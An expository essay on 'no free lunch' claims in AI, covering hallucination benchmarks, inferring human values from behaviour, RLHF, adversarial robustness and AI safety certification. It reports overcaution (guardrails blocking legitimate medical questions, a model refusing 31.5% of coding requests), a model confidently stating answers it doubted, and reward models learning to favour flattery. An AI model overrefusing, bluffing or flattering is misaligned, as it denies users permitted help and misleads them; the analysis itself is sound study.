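Xu agrees that "I don't know" isn't simply a wrong answer, but objects that nobody wants a machine that can only repeat what it has memorised. In Xu's example, a machine given 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. This is a poor example because the two statements determine the answer, so even a learner that abstains whenever its data leave a question open would answer 2.

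Xu objects more convincingly that a second model, used to filter out the first one's errors, also has to generalise and can fail on new cases. The same is true of a learner that decides for itself when to abstain. Suppose the person likes only bowls that are both dark and sweet-smelling. The hot, dark, plain-smelling bowl is then not tasty, so the learner concludes that smell determines which bowls are tasty, and it is wrong about both pale, sweet-smelling bowls. Its policy avoids errors only if its assumption is true. The open-world argument is correct on this point. An inductive bias can mislead a learner in this way, as it can mislead people.

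### Hallucination and abstention in 2026

All of this supports the claim that a model which answers every question will be wrong about some possible input. How often models are wrong in use has to be measured, and it varies widely. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist. Among six mostly older models, the rate of hallucination ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The impossibility theorems apply equally to both models, so they can't explain the tenfold difference. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

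*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and doesn't penalise abstention, which matches Kalai and colleagues' penalty for t = 0.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on this version, 67. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must be wrong on roughly 12% and abstain or answer partially on the other 9%.

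For this benchmark, Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. The lowest rate is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Fable 5.2 has a rate of 12/21, or about 57%, even though no other model answers more questions correctly. A model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, *AA-Omniscience*, the lowest rate was 1%, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the share of correct answers.

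Developers face the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, with a slightly worse net result. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. No theorem makes such errors unavoidable, since the model could have expressed its doubt.

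OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures deserve some caution. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the company changed them to 2% and 9.4% around the launch and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

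Language models that write code sometimes recommend installing software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned were invented. The best model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%, so the lowest rate had not improved. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per response, 2.15%, but mainly because it refused 31.5% of the requests. Among the requests it accepted, the rate was about 3.1%. Even a rate this low can matter, because an attacker can publish malicious software under a name that models tend to invent. Checking each name against the official list of packages catches packages that don't exist, but not invented names that an attacker has already registered.

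## The claim that human values cannot be inferred from behaviour alone

Besides facts, a useful AI needs to know what people want, which they often don't say. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring this from their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even someone who knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't tell what the person wants without further assumptions. They call this a no free lunch result, but it is a separate theorem from the three in the first section and doesn't need a uniform prior.

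### Any behaviour fits any preferences

In this argument, a *policy* is what an agent does in each situation. A *reward function* scores how much the agent wants each action in each situation, from −1 to 1. A *planner* turns reward functions into policies, and so contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy.

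Suppose Anna can choose between an apple and crisps twice a day. She always takes the apple in the morning and the crisps in the evening. At least five explanations fit this policy.

| What Anna wants | How she acts on it | What an AI serving these wants would bring her |
|---|---|---|
| An apple both times | Takes what she wants in the morning, gives in to temptation in the evening | An apple both times |
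| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Anything |
| An apple in the morning, crisps in the evening | Always takes what she wants | An apple, then crisps |
| Crisps in the morning, an apple in the evening | Always takes the opposite of what she wants | Crisps, then an apple |
| Crisps both times | Takes the opposite of what she wants in the morning, and what she wants in the evening | Crisps both times |

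All five explanations predict the same choices, so watching Anna choose snacks for another year wouldn't help to decide between them. Most people would nevertheless consider only the first and third.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. They prove this in one line by choosing the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is.

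If Anna always prefers one snack to the other, there are four possible reward functions and four possible policies. A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. For each reward function, 64 of them lead to what Anna actually does. Someone who thought all planners equally likely, whatever Anna wants, would therefore learn nothing about her wants from her behaviour. The theorem doesn't assume that planners are equally likely. It shows only that behaviour rules out no reward function. Some reward functions may still be more probable than others, depending on which planners are probable.

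This ignorance can lead an AI to do harm. Suppose it has to pick one of two snacks for Anna, and the one she wants is worth 1 to her and the other −1. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no method can guarantee less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general version of this result from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever an AI does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

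Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is, which is separate from his argument about induction. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper and published its reviews, saw little new in this first step and thought the important contribution was the second step, about simplicity.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

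Occam's razor is the usual way around a no free lunch theorem, as the section on specialised models described. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here because the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with the behaviour is not the sensible one. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

Any compatible pair yields the policy by a short program that applies the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, short programs can turn the policy into three *degenerate* pairs:

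- a reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that always produces this policy;
- a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest reward;
- the negative of that reward function, with a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward.

These correspond to the second, third and fourth explanations of Anna's choices. If each conversion adds at most c bits, then

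K(policy) − c ≤ K(any compatible pair) and K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(policy) + c.

The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 2c bits longer than the simplest pair. If a person's policy takes a billion bits to describe and c is 100, the difference is at most 200 bits.

Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't exclude all the degenerate pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can mix the explanations. For example, one could suppose that Anna follows a routine in the morning and does exactly what she wants in the evening.

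The sensible explanation, by contrast, is probably longer, because it also has to specify which actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to include how strong it is in each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and the same person can change their mind after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that these judgements contain a lot of information that the behaviour doesn't.

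This part of the argument is a conjecture and is less secure than the rest. It requires the sensible explanation to be more complex than the behaviour it explains, which is already complex. Nobody knows whether brains contain wants and a separate process that acts on them. If Anna's does, describing the two might be the shortest way to describe her behaviour, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

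The argument about opposites does not depend on the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and alters the complexity by only a few bits. Which of the two explanations is simpler may depend on the programming language. In prediction, enough data can overcome a bad choice of language, but these two explanations predict the same data, so no amount of data can favour one over the other.

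This is also why the simplicity of the world doesn't help. A preference for simple rules is useful in prediction because such rules tend to be right about new cases, but all compatible pairs are equally right about those. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the paper, compares this with physics, where a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts would work as well in practice as Einstein's. The choice of explanation does matter for preferences, because an AI that acts on the wrong one will bring Anna the wrong snack. A comment under the post points out that an AI might conclude that a coffee drinker would really prefer to drink less coffee, but by similar reasoning it could conclude that people who avoid heroin really want it and are making a mistake.

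### The assumptions people already share

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They hope a few of these would be enough for the AI to infer the rest from data.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell is less worried. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Human Compatible* (2019), he says it is logically possible that the chess champion Garry Kasparov wanted to lose every game but was so irrational that he kept playing the best moves, and even celebrated his wins by mistake. Russell objects that this takes away the meaning of the word "preference". He proposes to assume *minimal rationality*, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. Under this assumption, someone who takes a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal wants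 the money.

Russell's proposal is itself a normative assumption, and he says that he and Armstrong don't radically disagree. The proposal rules out the perverse explanations but helps less with ordinary weaknesses. If an apple or crisps counts as an obvious choice, minimal rationality implies that Anna wants crisps in the evening, even if she is trying to give them up. Russell recognises that harder cases require knowledge of human limitations. For example, an AI that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo, had wanted to lose.

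Russell also wants machines to remain uncertain about human preferences, so that they ask permission and let people switch them off. This is sensible, but it doesn't replace the assumption. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to a reward function R and its opposite −R. Every action then has an expected reward of zero, which gives the machine no basis for choosing between actions. If it instead gives R a probability of 99%, the expected reward of each action is 0.98 times what R assigns, and the machine will act much as if it were certain of R. The assumption can therefore be tentative, but someone has to supply it, because observing behaviour will never move the machine from 50% to 99%.

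People disagree about how many assumptions are needed. A reader commenting on an earlier version of Armstrong's argument suggested that a few obvious constraints would be enough. For example, if the reader picks up a knife and makes a sandwich, we can rule out any explanation in which he wanted to stab himself. Armstrong replied that such examples exclude many reward functions but leave far too many. If each constraint halves the number of candidates, it takes 1,000 constraints to single out one reward function among 2^1,000.

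People routinely guess each other's wants correctly, which is a natural objection to the argument. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* explains this by our shared psychology. Evolution has given people very similar assumptions about one another, so their guesses tend to agree. It describes programmers who want to filter out clickbait, roughly defined as posts that people click on but don't really want to see. Click data can't identify such posts, so the programmers use their own judgement whenever they label an example or correct an error. This usually works because they resemble their users, but it may fail where they don't. Such success is compatible with the theorem, which implies only that it doesn't come from observing behaviour alone.

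Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because their answers are also behaviour, and they may lie or be mistaken. *Normative assumptions regret* considers someone who reacts differently to getting a sword and getting an iPhone. If we assume that expressions of regret are informative, we can conclude that this person values the sword more. But that doesn't rule out a perfectly irrational person who wants the sword, tries to lie about it and fails, so we have to assume some competence as well as some honesty. Both assumptions are reasonable in everyday life, and if we make them, a single sentence from Anna about her diet would settle a question that a year of watching her couldn't.

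Human writing contains many more such sentences about what people wanted, why they failed and what they regretted. In an online talk, Armstrong hoped to use the vast psychological literature in this way, but thought an AI would need a "critical mass" of assumptions before it could make sense of it. He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest. Language models have since made this hope more realistic. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, assumes that they understand social norms. A model trained on enough text can predict that most people would explain Anna's evening crisps by temptation. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because developers still have to assume that what people write about each other's motives is roughly right. They also have to make the model act on these explanations, because it could predict them without being guided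 by them.

### What one can infer with a model of the planner

Later research has mostly assumed a particular planner and asked what one can then infer. A common choice is the *Boltzmann* model, in which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(βR), where R is the option's reward and β measures how rational the person is. Suppose Anna chooses crisps at lunch 73% of the time and an apple 27% of the time. Then

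β × (reward of crisps − reward of apple) = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

Her choices determine only the product of β and the difference in reward. She may like crisps much more and choose carelessly (β = 0.5 and a difference of 2), or like them slightly more and choose carefully (β = 4 and a difference of 0.25). If β = −1, she prefers the apple but tends to choose against her preference. Researchers exclude this last possibility by assuming that β is positive, which is a normative assumption. According to *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), standard methods either fix β in advance or estimate it together with the reward.

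*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) uses assumptions like these and reports recovering people's values from their choices "at fine resolution and with calibrated uncertainty". This doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because the method includes a model of how people choose. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the model is wrong, inference still yields a well-defined reward function, but it may not be the person's own.

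*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusions depend on the planner. It studies people who are still finding out what they like, such as a new user of a film service. The paper first assumes only that the user's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then predict the best choice well by assuming the user's latest choice is the best. If the user's total loss over 10,000 choices is at most 100, the observer's is at most 101. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much the user likes the other films. Someone who has settled on thrillers would behave the same way whether they found comedies almost as good or couldn't stand them.

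The next assumption is that the user is a Boltzmann planner whose estimates of the rewards improve over time. An observer who knows how the user makes mistakes can then also learn from them how strong the user's preferences are, because the user still sometimes chooses the second-best option, and does so more often when it is nearly as good as the best.

No model of human choice is exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions under which common models tolerate such errors. They also report earlier experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, though better models reduced them. Being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. If the shop had run out of apples by the evening, we can't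 infer from Anna's buying crisps that she preferred them to apples. Being wrong about β is less harmful. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an expert whose β differs from the one the learner assumes. The expert then behaves as if every reward were multiplied by the same factor, and the resulting loss grows only with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch does little damage.

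### Human feedback and written principles

Developers of language models rely on similar assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the comparisons is the Boltzmann model with two options, so it assumes that people choose the better answer more often than not. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) argues that AI researchers have largely adopted the idea of inferring values from behaviour without considering alternatives.

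The assumption is harmless for many questions, since people can usually tell a helpful answer from a useless one. It fails when they make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. With β = 1, the reward model will score the more flattering answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. The raters may enjoy flattery, or they may want candour and be swayed against their own wishes. More comparisons of the same kind would measure the 0.41 more precisely but would not show which explanation is correct.

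Training can make such an error worse, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, names finding the conditions under which this optimisation remains safe as one of the field's most important open problems. Developers also have to choose which comparisons to ask people to make. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that there are infinitely many, and that selecting a few already requires a view of what matters.

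Written principles can supply the norms that the comparisons lack. In *constitutional AI*, developers write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. They can include a principle against flattery, so that the model treats the raters' 60% as a mistake. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the training signal is still descriptive, since it records only whether an answer matches an instruction, and that no amount of such data can establish what ought to be done. That is true, but developers don't need to derive the norm from data if they can state it. The model can interpret a word like "flattery" because it has learned from human text how people use it. People still have to judge whether the principle is a good one.

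Principles are less help with mistakes that nobody has noticed. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses a case where two possible reward functions differ only on questions where the feedback is misleading. How hard it is to tell them apart depends on how common such questions are, how strong the bias is and how much is at stake, and additional information can remove the difficulty. Suppose raters prefer a program that looks tidy but has a security flaw they can't see. Their comparisons could reflect a wish for either tidy programs or secure ones. If the developers also run an automated attack on each program and show the raters the results, the raters' choices will start to show which they want.

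## The claim that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust

If someone changes the pixels of a photograph very slightly, in a pattern calculated to mislead a particular image classifier, the classifier may label a cat as a truck even though people see no difference. The altered photograph is called an *adversarial example*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that such changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance. Ordinary tests therefore almost never reveal these mistakes. Benchmarks usually limit how far an attacker may change each colour value of each pixel, commonly to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. A classifier's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. Its *robust accuracy* is the share that it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit.

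The best-known defence is *adversarial training*. At each step, a program searches for the most harmful permitted change to each training image, and the network learns from the altered images. This often lowers clean accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported that a network trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way had a clean accuracy of 92.2% and a robust accuracy of 0%. Adversarial training raised the robust accuracy to 41.9% but reduced the clean accuracy to 79.6%. They argued that such a loss may be unavoidable. The paper's original title was *There Is No Free Lunch in Adversarial Robustness (But There Are Unexpected Benefits)*.

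### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues prove their result for an artificial task. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the d other features is the label times a small number η, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 features reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time.

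An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can't reverse the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the expected average of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces the averaging classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

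No classifier for this task combines the advantages of both. The attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label. An attacked example whose first feature is right therefore looks just like an unattacked example of the other class whose first feature is wrong, so a classifier that labels one correctly mislabels the other.

Suppose its clean accuracy is 99%. The first feature is wrong in 5% of unattacked examples, so the classifier can be mistaken about at most a fifth of these. It is then right about at most a fifth of the attacked examples whose first feature is right. Since these make up 95% of attacked examples, its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. (Being right about the other 5% doesn't raise this ceiling, because it would cost clean accuracy on a much larger group.) In general, if the first feature is right with probability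 p and the clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

When p = 95%, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 95%, and one with 96% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%. Each further point of clean accuracy lowers the maximum robust accuracy by another 19 points.

More training data wouldn't remove the limit, which applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. On real data, however, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It reduced clean accuracy only with larger training sets.

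### Data in which almost every input is near a mistake

*Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) presents a "Strong No Free Lunch Theorem" that covers many kinds of data. It assumes that each class is *concentrated*, meaning that almost every point in the class lies close to any region containing a noticeable share of the class. The exact condition is an inequality due to Michel Talagrand, which holds, for example, for normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere.

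Concentration is much stronger with many features than with two or three. Suppose the members of a class vary independently in 10,000 features, with a standard deviation of σ in each. Two typical members are about 141σ apart in a straight line. But any region that contains 1% of the class is within 6.1σ of at least 99% of the class.

The theorem follows if we take this region to be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Let e be its error rate on the class, and let

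c = σ √(2 ln(1/e)).

If the attacker can move each input by a distance s greater than c, the classifier's accuracy on the class is at most

exp(−(s − c)² / 2σ²).

For an error rate of 1%, c is 3.03σ, and at twice that distance the accuracy is at most 1%. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, raises c only to 5.26σ, so the change the attacker needs less than doubles.

The theorem's conclusion doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, because c is then infinite. In one of the cases the theorem covers, the two classes lie on two spheres with the same centre. Every classifier that makes some errors is vulnerable in this case, but one that measures the distance from the centre makes no errors, and small changes to the input don't make it misclassify.

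Dohmatob also states a version for attacks that may change every feature slightly, the kind most benchmarks allow. With n features, this version divides c by √n, but it does not hold in general. Suppose the first of 10,000 features is normally distributed around +3 in one class and −3 in the other, with σ = 1, and the other features are noise. A classifier that looks only at the sign of the first feature has an error rate of 0.13%. According to the formula, changing each feature by 0.073 should reduce its accuracy to 0.13% or less. Its accuracy is still 99.8%, because moving the first feature by 0.073 rarely changes its sign. The attacker may make a large change in total but can't concentrate it on the feature that matters. The version for straight-line distance doesn't have this problem.

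Dohmatob tested the prediction on MNIST, using a network with 98% clean accuracy. As the permitted change grew, accuracy fell slowly at first and then steeply, which is consistent with the theorem. This is weak evidence that digits are concentrated, because any classifier fails once the changes are large enough. Dohmatob calls for more extensive experiments.

### Whether real images meet the assumptions

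Each result fixes a kind of data and shows that every sufficiently accurate classifier, or every imperfect one, is vulnerable on it. Neither result averages over all problems or uses a prior over target functions. The existence version of the no free lunch theorem instead fixes the learner and finds a problem on which that learner fails. It is also about what a learner can infer from limited data, whereas these two results would hold even with unlimited data. What they imply for image classifiers depends on whether real images resemble the data they assume.

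*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether real images are concentrated enough to explain the failures of real classifiers. The researchers searched for a set of images that a classifier could get wrong, with few other images close enough for an attacker to alter them into members of the set. On CIFAR-10, they found a set that contains 6% of the test images and comes within 8/255 of only 18%. So concentration doesn't rule out a classifier with a clean accuracy of 94% and a robust accuracy of 82%.

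They also compared their estimate with a leading robust network from 2018, which got 13% of unaltered images wrong and 53% of attacked ones. For a set of errors covering roughly 13% of images, only 29% of images were within the attacker's reach, so concentration can account for little more than half of the network's failures under attack. On MNIST, the share within reach was 8% and the network's error rate under attack was 11%, already close to the estimated limit. The search shows only that suitable sets of errors exist, and training a classifier that makes exactly those errors could be much harder.

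In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 8/255 is about 0.031. Their datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

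| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between training images of different classes | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |
| Usual attack size | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

Once a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images are set aside from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, images of different classes are more than twice the attack size apart in every dataset. An accurate and robust classifier requires this separation. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so a classifier that chooses the nearest class is always right, with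 or without the attack. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size.

The task Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such separation. The weak features have almost the same distribution in both classes, so an example of one class can lie arbitrarily close to an example of the other. Their proof also needs an attacker who can cancel the difference between the class averages of the weak features. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

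This is a good reply to the impossibility claim, but it has two limits. Yang and colleagues measured finite sets of images and acknowledge that rarer images of different classes might be closer together. Building their classifier also requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, and no learner has that information. Separation guarantees that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can learn it. If we randomly labeled a set of images that were all far apart, the classes would still be separated, but nobody could learn to predict the label of a new image.

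Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that learning is the obstacle. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 44% on test images. *Dropout*, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this gap. In one version of robust training on SVHN, it raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%.

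Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They pointed out that even if a perfect and robust classifier exists, networks may get their high accuracy from features that an attacker can easily manipulate, and lose accuracy when robust training stops them from using those features. This remains a plausible explanation of why the trade-off appears in practice, but it concerns how networks currently learn, and the theorem doesn't show that they must learn that way.

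### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust classifiers have improved a great deal since these papers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each network with the same combination of four attacks. The table shows the most robust network on each of three benchmarks and the best clean accuracy of any ordinary network.

| Benchmark | Attack size | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy of an ordinary network |
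|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The leading network of 2018 had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. Both figures are now higher, so that network wasn't at the limit of what is possible. The newest network in the ranking dates from 2024, and researchers have since found further ways to improve both figures. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), for example, reports that networks had higher clean and robust accuracy on all three benchmarks when they also learned from the internal features of a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

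Robust networks still have lower clean accuracy on average. Part of the difference between the last two columns arises because the ordinary networks have better designs, so Bunzel also compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10, 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, though one of the 30 robust networks for ImageNet was 0.4 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. These comparisons cover only networks built with existing methods, so they can't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

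Some of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from the benchmark itself. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network with a robust accuracy of 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and collected the 2,629 test images on which it failed under attack. Three people and GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked images. The researchers judged that 727 of them no longer fitted their original labels. Some showed nothing recognisable, and others clearly showed an object of a different class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. The benchmark counted the network's answers on these images as errors, though they sometimes matched the answer most of the people gave.

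If people could correctly classify all the images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%. By this estimate, people would also lose about 10 of the 25 percentage points that the best network loses on CIFAR-10. The estimate is rough, because the three people belonged to the research team and the attacker had tried to fool the network rather than them. It also qualifies the result of Yang and colleagues, because their ideal classifier, which would score 100% by giving every attacked image its original label, would have to contradict people about images that now show something else.

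That leaves the best network about 15 points behind people. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of its training data, much of which came from image generators. They predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. This would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time about 3,000 years. Relying on larger networks and more data alone is therefore impractical, but the estimate doesn't apply to better training methods.

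A newer explanation is that networks assign to each class an enormous number of images that nobody would put there. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. The images that an ordinary network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 by the same measure.

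This could explain why attacks succeed so easily. If the images that a network accepts as cats extend in almost every direction, a photograph of a truck is likely to have one of them nearby. In a simplified geometric model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that the average squared distance from a random image to such a region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region's number of dimensions rises from a few to all 3,072. Across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were also more robust. This correlation doesn't prove that fewer dimensions make a network more robust, and even the most robust networks accepted far too many images. But the excess is a property of the networks, not the photographs, so it gives no reason to think that a better network is impossible.

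### "No free lunch" as a name for trade-offs

Economists and engineers used "no free lunch" for unavoidable trade-offs long before Wolpert did, and many researchers still use it this way. A paper with the phrase in its title may have no connection with the theorems. One example is *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), which is about filters that check what people ask a language model and what it answers. The paper's "No Free Lunch Hypothesis" is that any attempt to minimise the remaining risk will make the system less useful or less convenient. For instance, a strict filter might block a legitimate medical discussion because it resembles a harmful request.

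The paper supports this hypothesis by testing existing guardrails on attacks and on harmless requests that look harmful. The method is reasonable, and anyone who has adjusted a spam filter will recognize the trade-off. But these tests are the only evidence for the hypothesis, and none of the three no free lunch theorems strengthens it. Tests of existing filters also can't show that the trade-off holds "necessarily", as the hypothesis states. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Making it stricter might change these figures to 95% and 10%. A filter that better distinguishes the two kinds of request might block 95% and 3%, improving both figures.

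Sometimes a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, for much the same reason as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask, in identical words, how much of a drug is lethal. A filter that receives only the words has to treat them alike, so it must either refuse the nurse or help the poisoner. Interpreting the request better can't change that, but information about who is asking can, for example if a hospital gives the model only to its own staff.

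## The claim that no AI system can be certified safe in general

*The Relativity of AGI*, a January 2026 paper by Angshul Majumdar, argues that nobody can certify a general AI as safe without stating which tasks the certificate covers. It calls claims of alignment that don't specify the tasks "formally ill-posed". Only the first of the paper's three arguments for this uses a no free lunch theorem.

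### The no free lunch step

Majumdar defines AGI by nine conditions, which refer to a task distribution, a score between 0 and 1 for each task, and a budget of computing time and other resources. The breadth condition requires the system to reach a certain score on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ. Another limits how often the system may break its safety rules.

The paper discussed in the section on general intelligence uses the averaged version of the theorem to argue that nobody can call a learner general without specifying a task distribution. But the theorem compares learners, whereas a safety certificate covers a finished system.

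The paper's formal results don't depend on the theorem. One of them is that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's average score under the least favourable distribution equals its score on its worst task. Majumdar infers that no system can count as general under every distribution. But a system that scores high enough on its worst task has a high enough average under every distribution. Similarly, a program that can't send e-mail never breaks a rule against sending it, whatever tasks people give it. So some safety guarantees hold under every task distribution. Such guarantees are much harder to get for a rule like "never give harmful medical advice", because the same sentence can help one patient and harm another.

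### How much damage a small shift can do

The second argument is that tiny changes in the task distribution can destroy a system's generality or safety. Majumdar measures the change by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. Replacing a random 1% of a system's tasks with others produces a distance of at most 1%.

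The theorem assumes that the system fails on at least one task. For any η greater than δ, its proof constructs a new distribution, within distance η of the original, under which the system lacks breadth. The new distribution draws a task from the original with probability 1 − η and, with probability η, selects a task on which the system fails. The system therefore fails with probability at least η, which is more than the permitted δ.

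The paper concludes that "arbitrarily small" shifts can have this effect, but its theorem requires a shift larger than δ. Suppose δ is 5% and the system fails on 1% of tasks. A shift of distance d raises the probability of the failing tasks by at most d, so the system still has breadth after any shift of up to 4%. Only a system that is already at the 5% limit can lose breadth through an arbitrarily small shift.

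Average performance can't collapse either. For scores between 0 and 1,

average score = ∫₀¹ P(score > t) dt.

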